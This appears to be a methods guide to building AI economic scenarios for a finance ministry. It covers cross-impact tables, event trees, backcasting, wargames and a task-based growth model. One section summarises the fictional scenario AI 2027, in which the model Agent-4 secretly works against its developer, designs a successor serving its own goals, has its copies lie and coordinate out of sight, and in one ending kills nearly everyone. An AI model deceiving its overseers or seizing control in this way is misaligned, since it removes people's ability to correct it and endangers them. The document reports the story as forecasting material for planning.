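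Suppose the finance ministry has three drivers. AI capability advances slowly or fast, adoption by the country's firms is narrow or wide, and resistance to AI at work from workers, courts and voters is weak or strong. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| If this level holds | Effect on fast capability | Effect on wide adoption | Effect on strong resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow capability | | −2 | −2 |
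| Fast capability | | +2 | +2 |
| Narrow adoption | −1 | | +1 |
| Wide adoption | +2 | | −3 |
| Weak resistance | 0 | +1 | |
| Strong resistance | 0 | −3 | |

The opposite level always gets the same score with the sign reversed, so fast capability gives narrow adoption −2. A positive total favours fast, wide or strong, and a negative total favours slow, narrow or weak.

Each score needs a reason. Here, better AI is more useful but also frightens people. Users' payments fund the training of better models. People who rely on AI every day object to it less. Resistance stops firms from using AI but has no direct effect on the companies that develop it.

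One possible combination is fast capability, wide adoption and weak resistance. Capability gets +2 from wide adoption and 0 from weak resistance, and the total of +2 favours fast capability. Adoption gets +2 from fast capability and +1 from weak resistance, and the total of +3 favours wide adoption. Resistance gets +2 from fast capability and −3 from wide adoption, and the total of −1 favours weak resistance. The combination is consistent because each total favours the level it already contains.

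The combination of slow capability, narrow adoption and strong resistance is inconsistent. The totals for capability (−1) and adoption (−5) favour slow and narrow, which match the combination. But resistance gets −2 from slow capability and +1 from narrow adoption, and the total of −1 favours weak resistance, not strong. AI with such limited capability would not sustain public anger for long.

| Capability, adoption, resistance | Capability total | Adoption total | Resistance total | Result |
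|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, narrow, weak | −1 | −1 | −1 | Consistent |
| Slow, narrow, strong | −1 | −5 | −1 | Fails on resistance |
| Slow, wide, weak | +2 | −1 | −5 | Fails on capability and adoption |
| Slow, wide, strong | +2 | −5 | −5 | Fails on all three |
| Fast, narrow, weak | −1 | +3 | +3 | Fails on all three |
| Fast, narrow, strong | −1 | −1 | +3 | Fails on capability |
| Fast, wide, weak | +2 | +3 | −1 | Consistent |
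| Fast, wide, strong | +2 | −1 | −1 | Fails on adoption and resistance |

None of the twelve pairs of levels is impossible, so morphological analysis would have kept all eight combinations. The cross-impact balance keeps two because it accounts for the strength of each influence and adds together influences that act in different directions.

The result, however, depends heavily on the scores. In a small country, firms' spending on AI makes almost no difference to the revenue of American AI companies, so the score for narrow adoption's effect on fast capability should perhaps be 0 instead of −1. That change alone would make the combination of fast capability, narrow adoption and strong resistance consistent, because the two capability levels would then tie and the rule allows ties. A score of −1 excludes this scenario, which matters a great deal to a finance ministry because growth could surge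 if the resistance faded.

Experts might also dispute the original table's −3 for wide adoption's effect on resistance. Perhaps people who lose their jobs to AI fight it, and the score should be +1. With that change to the original table, the boom with weak resistance fails, and only the slow, narrow, weak combination survives. Transformation Economy appears to include something like this backlash, because it describes mass protests alongside very wide adoption.

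That scenario also shows a limit of the consistency rule. With the +1 score, the combination of fast capability, wide adoption and strong resistance fails because the resistance would eventually push adoption back down, but that could take ten years. Only combinations where the drivers could settle pass the rule, and a set of scenarios for 2030 can reasonably include one where they haven't settled yet.

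Adding up scores also assumes that one driver's influence does not depend on the level of another. Low security normally discourages adoption, but Take-Off combines the lowest security score with an adoption score of 4, because countries racing each other ignore the warnings. An analyst can add a score for rivalry's effect on adoption, but cannot use this method to show that rivalry removes the effect of security.

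Experts also have to provide many scores, because A's influence on B is scored separately from B's influence on A. The method therefore takes two judgements for each pair of levels from different drivers. The UK's six five-level drivers would need 750 scores. With three levels per driver, they would need 270, which is tedious but possible. The analyst should ask for a written reason with each score, then change the scores one point at a time to see which combinations remain consistent. Where experts disagree about a score, it is better to run the method once with each expert's table than to average them, because averaging −3 and +1 gives −1, which reflects neither expert's view.

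### Choosing a final few

A consistent combination may still add nothing to a set that already contains a similar one. Abdelwahed and colleagues propose a rule that anyone can check: no two scenarios in a set may end with the same levels on all the drivers. They illustrate it with a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise, with two drivers, whether the oil cartel acts together and whether the region is at war. A story in which war breaks out and then the cartel splits counts as the same scenario as one in which the cartel splits first, because both end with a divided cartel and a war.

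Abdelwahed and colleagues have automated this with a program called Polyscene. Its inputs are a description of the present and a list of possible events, each with conditions for when it can happen. It searches for chains of events up to a set length and returns one story for each different outcome. Each story must change something the organisation cares about, such as an importer's ability to buy oil, and end differently from what the organisation expects. In the Shell example, chains of up to three events produce two scenarios: an embargo after a war, and continued growth after the cartel splits. A scenario with both a war and a divided cartel needs a fourth event, so the limit excludes it. Morphological analysis and cross-impact balances would accept a combination even if it couldn't be reached from the present.

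The program's case studies are about wars and shipping. The war study covers six countries, including Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. They form 15 pairs, each of which could be at war or not, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible outcomes. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, the program found eight outcomes. Five pairs were at war in at least one of them. Three of those five pairs did fight by January 2026, and none of the other ten pairs did. However, the researchers chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration rather than a test.

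In the shipping results, however, the program did not find the factory stoppages that followed attacks on Red Sea shipping in January 2024, because it took more than five events to reach a stoppage in the model. It also could not produce the switch to rail across Panama during a drought, because the model did not include a railway. An AI version would have the same weakness, and a list of possible AI events would be much harder to write than a list of shipping events.

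The rule is still useful without the program. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* introduces its five scenarios with two variables: whether automated research makes AI progress fast or gradual, and whether one dominant developer or several competing ones lead. These variables allow only four combinations, so at least two of the five scenarios must share one. Those scenarios may well differ on the Centre's other parameters, but readers have to find the differences themselves.

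Each of the Centre's scenarios also has two endings, which can differ more than separate scenarios usually do. Both endings of "Plateau" begin with a shortage of the data and money needed for further progress, and a leading company betting on one last enormous training run. In the first, the results are disappointing and AI shares crash, but by 2029 AI is a cheap and ordinary tool. In the second, the run succeeds and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. Researchers break its safeguards, unrestricted versions spread online, and hackers use them for automated attacks that overwhelm small companies and local governments. A cybersecurity agency should treat these endings as two scenarios, though a pensions ministry could probably treat them as one.

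For drivers with five levels, the rule against shared outcomes is too weak, because two scenarios that differ by one point on one driver would pass. A simple alternative is to add up the differences in score across all the drivers. With the six UK drivers, the total can be at most 24 points. The closest scenarios, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, are 8 points apart, and the furthest, Slow Burn and Take-Off, are 17 apart, so the set has no near-duplicates by this measure.

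But scenarios with similar scores can have very different outcomes. On capability, adoption and displacement, the three drivers that most directly affect growth, the closest pair is Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, 3 points apart out of a possible 12. Yet one is a boom and the other has high unemployment and weak growth. A planner who dropped one of them as a near-duplicate would lose the most informative comparison in the set. It is safer to work out roughly what each scenario would mean for the decision, then merge those that would lead to the same action.

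Scenarios can also differ widely and still leave a gap. Every UK scenario with capability of 3 or more has adoption of 4 or 5, so none covers very capable AI that firms barely use. Using only part of the set can widen the gap. The Government Office for Science describes how England's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios. The department assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It argued that the question for health care is how the country uses advanced AI, not whether it will exist. That assumption is reasonable in 2026, but it leaves the department with no scenario in which it redesigns services around AI that then arrives late.

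To find such gaps, a planner can draw a grid of the two or three most important drivers and mark where each scenario falls. For each empty cell, the planner should either explain why it is empty or add a scenario. The finance ministry would probably end up with four scenarios: slow progress with little adoption; fast progress with wide adoption and stable jobs; fast progress with wide adoption, mass unemployment and weak demand; and fast progress with resistance keeping AI out of most workplaces.

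## Laying out branching paths and decision points

The finance ministry's four scenarios are end states, which describe the world at a given date. A path is the sequence of events that leads there. An end state is enough for some decisions. For example, a school planning for the skills its pupils will need in 2040 can mostly ignore how the economy gets there. But a ministry that borrows every year needs to consider the path as well, because its debt in 2035 depends on what happens in all the years before.

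Suppose GDP would stay at 100 without AI, and AI raises it to 120 by the tenth year. It could get there by rising 2 points a year, or by staying at 100 for eight years and then rising 10 points in each of the last two. The extra output over the decade adds up to 110 on the steady path (2 + 4 + … + 20) but only 30 on the late one (10 + 20). If the government collects 40% of GDP in tax, the late path brings in 32 less revenue, or about a third of a year's GDP. A ministry that had spent that money in advance would have 32 more in debt, before interest.

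### Building a tree

An event tree shows several paths at once. The planner lists the branch points in date order, marks each as a choice or a chance event, writes down what follows each option or outcome, and merges branches that lead to the same situation. Here is an invented tree for a ministry considering a permanent tax cut that it hopes AI-driven growth will pay for.

| Date | Branch point | Type | If yes | If no |
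|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Can AI agents reliably run month-long office projects? | Chance | Firms could automate much of their office work | Firms keep using AI as an assistant |
| 2029 | Does the ministry cut taxes? | The ministry's choice | Revenue falls by a fixed share of GDP | Revenue stays on trend |
| 2030 | Do courts make firms liable for their agents' mistakes? | Someone else's choice | Firms keep agents out of important work until after 2035 | Firms are free to use agents widely |
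| 2032 | Do firms reorganise their work around agents? | Chance | Growth surges | Growth stays near trend |

The type matters because planners should put probabilities, if any, only on things they don't control. The ministry decides whether to cut the tax, so estimating a 60% chance of a cut makes little sense. The ministry can't be sure how the courts will rule, but the government might influence the ruling by changing the law. Thousands of separate firms decide whether to reorganise, so the ministry may as well treat the result as chance.

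Four questions with two answers each give 16 paths, but some end early. If agents stay unreliable, the last two questions hardly matter, and if courts impose liability, firms don't reorganise before 2035. That leaves eight paths. The ministry can reduce these to six outcomes by merging "courts impose liability" with "firms are free to reorganise but don't", because both lead to capable AI that firms barely use.

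A planner can safely merge two branches only if the difference between them no longer affects anything the planner cares about. The ministry should therefore keep the branch where agents are unreliable separate from the one where agents are reliable but nobody uses them, even if GDP in 2032 is much the same in both, because only in the second could growth surge later as people start using the agents.

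Without merging, trees quickly become unmanageable. Ten successive two-way branch points give 1,024 paths. If each branch point separates a fast year for AI from a slow one, and only the number of fast years matters, those paths merge into 11 end states. But the tax example shows that the order can matter a lot, and merging all paths with the same number of fast years discards that information.

Each added step also makes a path less likely. If a path has five steps, and each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole path has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. It is still the most likely of the 32 possible paths, since the next five have about 8% each, but it will probably not happen. This calculation requires the chance of each step given the earlier ones. If we know only that each event has an 80% chance overall, the chance of all five could be anything from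 0 to 80%, depending on how they are correlated.

### AI 2027: one branch point and two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known branching story about AI, has a single branch point. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its own AI models to speed up AI research. The story starts in mid-2025 and soon proceeds almost month by month.

| Date | AI | Economy |
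|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | OpenBrain releases a cheap, adaptable model | Share prices are up 30% for the year |
| July 2027 | The public gets a model better than OpenBrain's typical employee | Firms almost stop hiring new programmers |
| October 2027 | AI has made OpenBrain's work on algorithms about 50 times faster | AI does 25% of the remote jobs of 2024; unemployment is up 1 point in a year |
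| Mid-2028, race ending | The public gets superintelligent AI | GDP growth is "stratospheric" |
| End of 2028, race ending | AI directs the building of factories | Factories make a million robots a month |
| Mid-2030, race ending | AI kills nearly everyone | Robots and factories keep expanding |

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, shows signs of working against the company by September 2027. A whistleblower leaks the evidence in October, and a committee of ten executives and officials votes on whether to keep using the model.

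In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Quick fixes make the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 secretly designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. In the slowdown ending, two members switch sides and the committee votes 6–4 against carrying on. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, brings in outside researchers and catches the copies telling contradictory lies. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds a replacement that reasons in readable English. The replacement speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

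Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote forwards one period at a time, asking what would happen next, rather than ranking uncertainties to pick this branch point. They then scrapped the draft and started over, which produced the race ending. They added the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The race ending is exploratory, while the slowdown is partly normative because they chose the kind of ending and then looked for the likeliest way to reach it. They don't endorse every decision in the slowdown. In *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, a podcast by Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), Kokotajlo explains that with unlimited time they would have shown a spread of futures.

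This branch point is not ideal for a study of growth. In both endings, as Kokotajlo describes them, superintelligent AI spends 2028 building factories and making a great deal of money. The vote decides who controls the AI, which matters more than anything else in the story, but a finance ministry can learn little from it about revenue in 2029. *AI 2027* contains better candidates in its text and notes. One is the speed of progress during 2027, which it estimates could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, AI would surpass people at every task around the end of 2031 instead of the end of 2027.

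The detail is useful because it makes some of the scenario's claims easy to check. Kokotajlo and his co-authors forecast that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, in mid-2025, and that the leading AI company would earn $35 billion in 2026. Anyone can later grade the scenario by comparing such forecasts with what happened. Other claims are harder to check. The scenario depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research inside one secretive company, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own account of that.

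Writing out a path can also expose gaps in a person's thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland have run sessions in which people spend a few hours writing down how they expect AI to develop over the next couple of decades. On the podcast, Kokotajlo says that several people listed the advances they expected soon, wrote that superintelligence would follow 15 years later, and could not explain what would take so long, so they shortened their estimates. This is an anecdote from the organisers, and the exercise could also mislead people, since it is easier to write down a breakthrough than a delay with many small causes.

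The main drawback is that readers mistake the path for a forecast. This is easy to do with *AI 2027*, which presents itself as one of many possible futures but also as a best guess, and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". The title adds to the confusion. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the team's modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence, and that their medians were somewhat later.

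The gap between a mode and a median can be large. A forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The mode is then 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is an 80% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's median for the start of rapid, AI-driven progress had slipped to 2028 before publication. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post announcing the scenario, says the team kept 2027 because it was still his modal year and changing it would have been annoying.

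A second ending does little to prevent this misreading, because both endings share everything up to October 2027. If AI progress stalls in 2026, both are wrong. A branch well before the vote would have helped, even a rough one of a page or two. AI 2027 invited readers to write their own branches from wherever they thought the story first went wrong, and planned prizes for the best alternatives.

### Networks of small scenarios

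Feedback loops, such as the one between AI companies' revenue and the quality of their models, are hard to show in a tree because the planner has to write them out again for every year.

In scenario network mapping, which Dennis List developed in the 2000s, about 20 people work over several days to map 30 to 50 small scenarios instead of a few long ones. They draw arrows from causes to effects. "Firms run most customer service with AI" might have one arrow to "AI companies can afford larger training runs" and another to "call-centre towns lose their main employer". Each scenario can also contain smaller ones, so the customer service scenario could include separate ones about banks, airlines and shops.

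Gruetzemacher and Paradice proposed the method for mapping routes to human-level AI after an earlier attempt had disappointed its organisers. In 2009, 13 researchers met to agree on a roadmap, but they tended to favour routes that matched their own work. They produced seven milestones, such as learning to play unfamiliar video games, but did not agree on a route between them. The organisers concluded that the problem was like climbing a mountain with many ways up. A network can include all the routes, so a group can map them without first agreeing on one. Gruetzemacher and Paradice only argued that the method was worth trying, so their paper is not evidence that it works for AI.

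Forty scenarios allow 40 × 39, or 1,560, possible arrows, and at a minute each a group would need 26 hours to consider them all, so in practice people have to work on one cluster at a time. They should also write down how conditions combine when several arrows lead to the same scenario. For example, if cheap AI and clear liability rules both point to wide adoption, a reader needs to know whether either is enough or firms need both.

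### Working back from a chosen future

Backcasting is a way for a group to build normative scenarios. The group starts from a chosen future and ignores any branch that leads elsewhere, which greatly reduces the number of paths to consider.

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington on 12 June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. They split into two groups, and each group received a description of a good future in 2045. In "Rising Choir", robots do over 95% of daily tasks, the world economy is 20 times larger, and an AI tool lets billions of people vote directly on policy. In "The Singularis", people with AI implants live happily alongside people without them, and everyone works ten hours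 a week.

The organisers asked participants to imagine that they had written a bestseller in 2045 about how this future came about. Each group had to work out what people had done between 2025 and 2030, and what surprises had helped or got in the way. After an hour, a journalist interviewed a speaker from each group as if interviewing the book's author. Over lunch, historians presented case studies on job losses from machinery, the economic effects of technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth century. The groups then reworked their paths.

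The Singularis group found a path in which patients with chronic diseases ask for AI implants, regulators approve them as treatments, and the treatments gradually become enhancements for healthy people. The Rising Choir group spent most of the morning raising objections to its scenario instead of laying out a path to it. A 20-fold expansion by 2045 requires growth of about 16% a year for two decades, and participants sensibly pointed out that new technology has not always raised productivity and that several large countries expect their populations to shrink.

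In the afternoon, both groups moved on to broader questions about institutions and regulation. Participants ended the day calling for more flexible regulation, more technical expertise in government and new approaches to monopolies. Lempert and colleagues think the history helped to widen the discussion, but they did not formally evaluate it. The groups had also had the morning to get used to the task, which might explain the change equally well. Lempert and colleagues recommend that future workshops let participants write their own futures and use scenarios with more data. That seems right, because people will work harder to reach a future they want.

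### Role-play exercises

In a role-play exercise, also called a tabletop exercise or wargame, each person plays a decision-maker, such as the head of an AI company or a president. A facilitator describes the situation, the players choose what to do, and the facilitator announces the consequences and starts the next round. The method is most useful for finding choices. For example, someone playing a president may find it hard to ban a dangerous model when a rival country is two months behind, whereas a planner working alone may assume that the government would simply ban it.

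*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. It says the exercises forced much more concrete thinking than ordinary discussions and gave a better sense of the choices that governments and companies would face. This helps people write scenarios, but it doesn't show that the players behaved as real leaders would.

The results of these games are not reliable estimates of probability. If 15 of 25 games ended in a race, the true chance could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%, even if each game were an independent draw from the real range of futures. The games are not independent either, since the same organisers usually write the rules and invite the players. For growth, it would be worth running a version with a finance minister, a large employer, a trade union and a central bank, because their choices determine whether capable AI turns into output.

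### What the order of events means for growth

Output can lag far behind capability. Lempert and colleagues recount that electricity raised growth in stages, because people needed time and a lot of capital to adopt and refine it. The race ending of *AI 2027* assumes a far shorter delay. Its special economic zones, where AI runs the factories, would double in size in about a year even without outside trade. But a small sector that doubles every year still takes time to show up in GDP. If it starts at 1% of the economy and nothing else grows, total growth is 1% in the first year, about 2% in the second, 4% in the third and 24% in the sixth. For the first two years, anyone looking only at GDP could easily mistake this for an ordinary recovery.

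In *AI 2027*, the most important decision is a committee vote that comes before AI's economic effects are clear. Unemployment is still within its normal range, and economists disagree about what AI is doing to the economy. GDP is "ballooning" by December, but that is probably also the last month in which people could have kept control. A government that waited for the growth figures would have acted too late. A scenario that described only the end state in 2030 would include the growth and the loss of control but not which came first, so a planner could not tell whether growth figures would have given any warning.

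Order matters most when a choice is hard to undo. The ministry in the earlier example might gain £10 billion from its tax cut if the AI boom comes and lose £10 billion if it doesn't. Waiting until the boom is visible avoids the loss but reduces the gain to £7 billion. If p is the probability of a boom, acting now is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) on average and waiting is worth 7p, so the ministry should wait unless p is above about 77%. If it could reverse the tax cut quickly and lose only £2 billion when the boom doesn't come, acting now would make sense if p is above 40%.

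However, waiting can also be risky. In the race ending, the irreversible step is continuing with Agent-4, which requires no new action from the committee. The same team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is built around this problem. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the US and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI progress, spend a cautious decade on safety research and keep the process reversible, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Even this slowdown involves "economic growth roughly doubling every year", which presumably means that output doubles each year. If so, a government could have explosive growth without superintelligence, and would need to plan for the two separately.

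## Putting growth figures on a scenario

A finance ministry needs figures for growth, wages and unemployment before it can budget for a scenario such as "fast progress with wide adoption". Analysts usually produce these figures by choosing a value for each driver and running the values through an economic model.

The model by Korinek and colleagues is worth examining in detail because it uses almost the same drivers as the previous sections and converts them into figures for 2030. The Anthropic Institute published it in September 2026, with an online tool that lets anyone change the inputs. The institute is part of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models and gains when people expect AI to matter. Some of the inputs come from Anthropic's own data on how people use Claude. The paper carries a note that its views are the authors' own. It also includes every equation and input, so readers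 can check the arithmetic, but the choice of inputs warrants more caution than the calculation.

### From tasks to productivity

Three numbers determine how much AI raises productivity:

- **m** is the share of the economy's work that AI affects, with each task weighted by what employers paid for it before AI.
- **d** is diffusion, the share of those tasks' individual instances that people or firms actually perform with AI. If lawyers use AI on 40 of every 100 contracts they review, d is 0.4 for contract review.
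- **a** is the productivity gain on each instance, as a natural logarithm. A value of 0.45 means that productivity rises by a factor of e^0.45, or 1.57, so the cost of the task falls by 36%.

Multiplying m by d gives the share of all work done with AI, and multiplying by a gives the average gain across all work. Since labour accounts for only about 60% of costs, the effect on total factor productivity (TFP) is smaller:

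TFP gain ≈ labour share × (m × d × a + gain from extra ideas).

Korinek and colleagues use this approximation to explain their results, but they calculate the final figures by solving the full model. The table compares the approximate and full-model figures for their three scenarios.

| Value in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| d | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
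| a | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| m × d × a | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 |
| Gain from extra ideas | 0.0007 | 0.0020 | 0.0061 |
| TFP gain from the approximation | 0.8% | 3.4% | 16% |
| TFP gain from the full model | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. AI performs 4% of all work in the scenario, compared with 4.6% in his estimate, and TFP rises by 0.7%, compared with 0.66%.

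The approximation is too high in the extreme scenario because of bottlenecks. When AI makes some tasks much cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on them, and each further saving matters less.

The gain from extra ideas is tiny. In the model, the country spends the same share of GDP on research with or without AI, so AI increases research only by raising GDP. In the extreme scenario, this raises growth in the stock of ideas from 1.67% to 2.02% a year. If research stayed that much higher for decades, the stock would eventually be about 10% larger, but by 2030 it is only 0.6% larger.

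All three scenarios start from the same values in mid-2026, with m at 0.14 and d at 0.10. After that, m and d follow S-shaped curves to their 2030 values, while a either stays flat or rises in a straight line. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

The starting value of d is partly a guess. In a Census Bureau survey, 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, but Korinek and colleagues chose a lower figure because those firms use it for only some tasks and only some of the time. The starting value of m is based on the tasks people use Claude for at work, but the 2030 values span the range of Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of which tasks AI could feasibly do. A task that AI can do but that nobody gives to Claude therefore counts towards m in 2030 but not in 2026. Some of the rise in m from 0.14 to 0.2 in the modest scenario may come from this change of measure rather than from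 better AI.

The 2030 figures also describe 1 January 2030, so the growth rates cover 2029. A ministry that entered them in its 2030 budget would be using the previous year's growth rates.

### Why GDP rises more than productivity

TFP leaves out any growth in the amount of capital, and in this model that growth is large.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
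| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

When a firm automates a task, it needs fewer employees and more computers. This extra demand for capital raises its return, so investors supply more. The model assumes that the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting capital.

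In the substantial scenario, capital contributes more to the 8.3% rise in GDP than TFP does. In logarithms, TFP adds about 0.030. The capital stock is 13.8% larger, or 0.129 in logarithms, and multiplying by capital's average share of income (about 0.42) gives another 0.054. Higher unemployment subtracts about 0.005. The total is roughly 0.08, which corresponds to the 8.3% rise.

It may not be possible to build so much capital so quickly. The model starts with a capital stock worth about 3.5 years of GDP. Raising that by 56% in the three and a half years from mid-2026 means adding almost two years' worth of GDP, or more than half of GDP every year. Normal investment in the model, enough to cover depreciation and 2% growth, is only about a quarter of GDP. The substantial scenario needs extra investment of about 14% of GDP a year, which is still a lot.

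Korinek and colleagues accept that their assumption implies more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They defend it by arguing that computing equipment takes only a year or two to build and that investors worldwide can pay for it. That argument is fair for data centres in one country but hard to extend to half of GDP. When they assume that capital rises by only 1% for each 1% rise in its rental price, the GDP gain falls to 21% in the extreme scenario and 6.4% in the substantial one. With no extra capital, GDP could rise only about as much as TFP, or 13% in the extreme scenario. A ministry that accepts every assumption about AI in the extreme scenario could still reasonably plan for a GDP gain much smaller than 32%.

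### Jobs, wages and tax revenue

Two more inputs affect who receives the gains. The first is the automation share, which is the share of AI use in which AI does the task instead of helping a worker do it. It is 50% in the modest scenario, 75% in the substantial one and 90% in the extreme one. The second is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI takes over, which is 0.5, 0.25 and 0 in the same three scenarios.

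To a first approximation, neither input changes TFP, because a task becomes cheaper by the same amount whether AI replaces the worker or helps them. But both inputs matter a lot for wages. If software replaces a £40,000 job and saves the firm only £2,000, the worker still loses £40,000.

Labour's share of income therefore falls by a proportion of roughly m × d × automation share × (1 − new tasks per automated task). In the substantial scenario, this is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 7%, which takes the share from 60% to 56%. The same calculation gives 59.4% in the modest scenario and 43.8% in the extreme one. All three figures are close to the full model's results because the model's other effects on the labour share largely offset one another.

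To estimate unemployment, the model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, employ 62% of workers, and AI affects only them. The second group is everyone else, from electricians to care assistants. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, some cognitive workers have to move to the second group, and three frictions slow them down.

Slow wage adjustment is one friction. Wages for cognitive work don't fall immediately to the level at which firms would keep everyone on, so firms lay people off. In the model, half of the gap between current wages and that level closes each year.

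Recruitment is also slow. Each month, employers in the other occupations advertise only a fraction of the extra jobs they will need: 10% in the modest scenario, 25% in the substantial one and 50% in the extreme one.

The last friction is the difficulty of changing occupation. In the model, a displaced worker's search outside their own occupational group counts only 17% as much as a search within it. This figure fits American data, in which about one in seven unemployed people who found work changed group. Korinek and colleagues lower it to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, partly because so many people would be looking for work at the same time. Those lower values are assumptions, since AI has not yet displaced enough people to measure them.

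In the extreme scenario, cognitive wages end up 11.5% below their path without AI, and wages in other occupations end up 34% above theirs. Whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs depends heavily on how fast wages adjust. If cognitive wages fell at once, they would be 42% lower, and cognitive unemployment would be only 2.6%. If wages closed only 10% of the gap each year, cognitive workers who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. Economists have no agreed value for this speed, so quoting 17.9% unemployment without the range would be misleading.

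Total labour income in the extreme scenario is only 0.5% higher than without AI, because nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital, whose income rises by 81%. This matters for the ministry because most governments tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose, using invented rates, that it collects 40% of labour income and 20% of capital income. With GDP of 100 and no AI, revenue is 24 + 8 = 32. In the extreme scenario it is 24.1 + 14.5 = 38.6, which is 21% higher, while GDP is 32% higher. The ministry would also have to pay for three times as many unemployed people.

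Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income to the path it would have followed without AI. That is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20% better off, so it could fund the transfer, but no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

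### Turning people's expectations into inputs

The model can also show what a person's beliefs about AI imply for the economy. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for the paper in August 2026. It asked them when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

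The eight tasks ranged from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Of the respondents, 52% expected AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030. For the Nobel-level discovery, 39% expected AI to manage it by 2030, while 40% said it never would.

Korinek and colleagues converted each person's answers into inputs. To calculate m, they took the share of the eight tasks that the person expected AI to handle by 2030 and multiplied it by 95%, to allow for work that needs a person present, and by cognitive work's 62% share. The median person expected AI to handle six tasks, so m = 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.44. The other medians were 0.40 for d, 0.44 for a, and 47% for the automation share. The median search time was about eight months, compared with three in normal times.

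The researchers then ran the model once for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030. (A random part of the sample had answered about 2027 instead.) The median GDP gain was 8.6%, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. A quarter of respondents gave answers that implied a gain of less than about 3%, and another quarter's implied more than about 19%.

None of these people forecast GDP, and the result is sensitive to how the researchers converted their answers. Cognitive workers also estimated how much of their own working time goes to tasks that AI could do about as well as they can by 2030. Their median answer was 27%, whereas their answers about the eight tasks implied 71%. Using the 27% figure would make m about 0.17, which is lower than in the modest scenario, and would reduce the product m × d × a from about 0.077 to 0.030. People may underestimate how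 replaceable they are, or the eight tasks may be a poor sample of what office workers do. Either way, the public's agreement with the substantial scenario is weaker than it looks.

The method should work better inside an organisation. A ministry could ask its own economists and technologists the five questions, run the model on each person's answers, and find out which input causes most of their disagreement.

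### What the model leaves out

The model covers only cognitive work, so m can never exceed 0.62 and robots never automate warehouse work. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely for this reason. Leaving out physical work probably matters little over three years, but over ten it could matter more than anything the model includes.

The model also leaves out demand. Laid-off workers spend less, which can lead to further job losses. Without this effect, the model can combine 12% unemployment with 15% growth, but it cannot produce the UK's Transformation Economy scenario, where mass unemployment cancels most of the gains. The ministry's own scenario of mass unemployment and weak demand therefore needs a different model, or at least an explicit deduction from this one's results. The model also omits financial crises, ordinary recessions, catastrophes and political conflict.

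The growth figures could also be too low because, in the model, research makes workers more productive but never makes AI better at automating tasks. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development has to set m and a to reflect that. Korinek and colleagues accept that the effect of AI on innovation is probably larger than their estimate, and that their model cannot produce runaway growth.

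The figures are for the United States, which has the leading AI companies. Other countries' shares of the gains would depend on who owns the capital. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) describes a model with many regions and several generations of people, built to study how new technology affects government budgets and the distribution of income between countries.

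### When machines might do everything

For scenarios beyond 2030, it matters most whether AI will eventually be able to do every task. In Korinek and Suh's model, that depends on whether the complexity of human tasks, measured in computation, has a limit.

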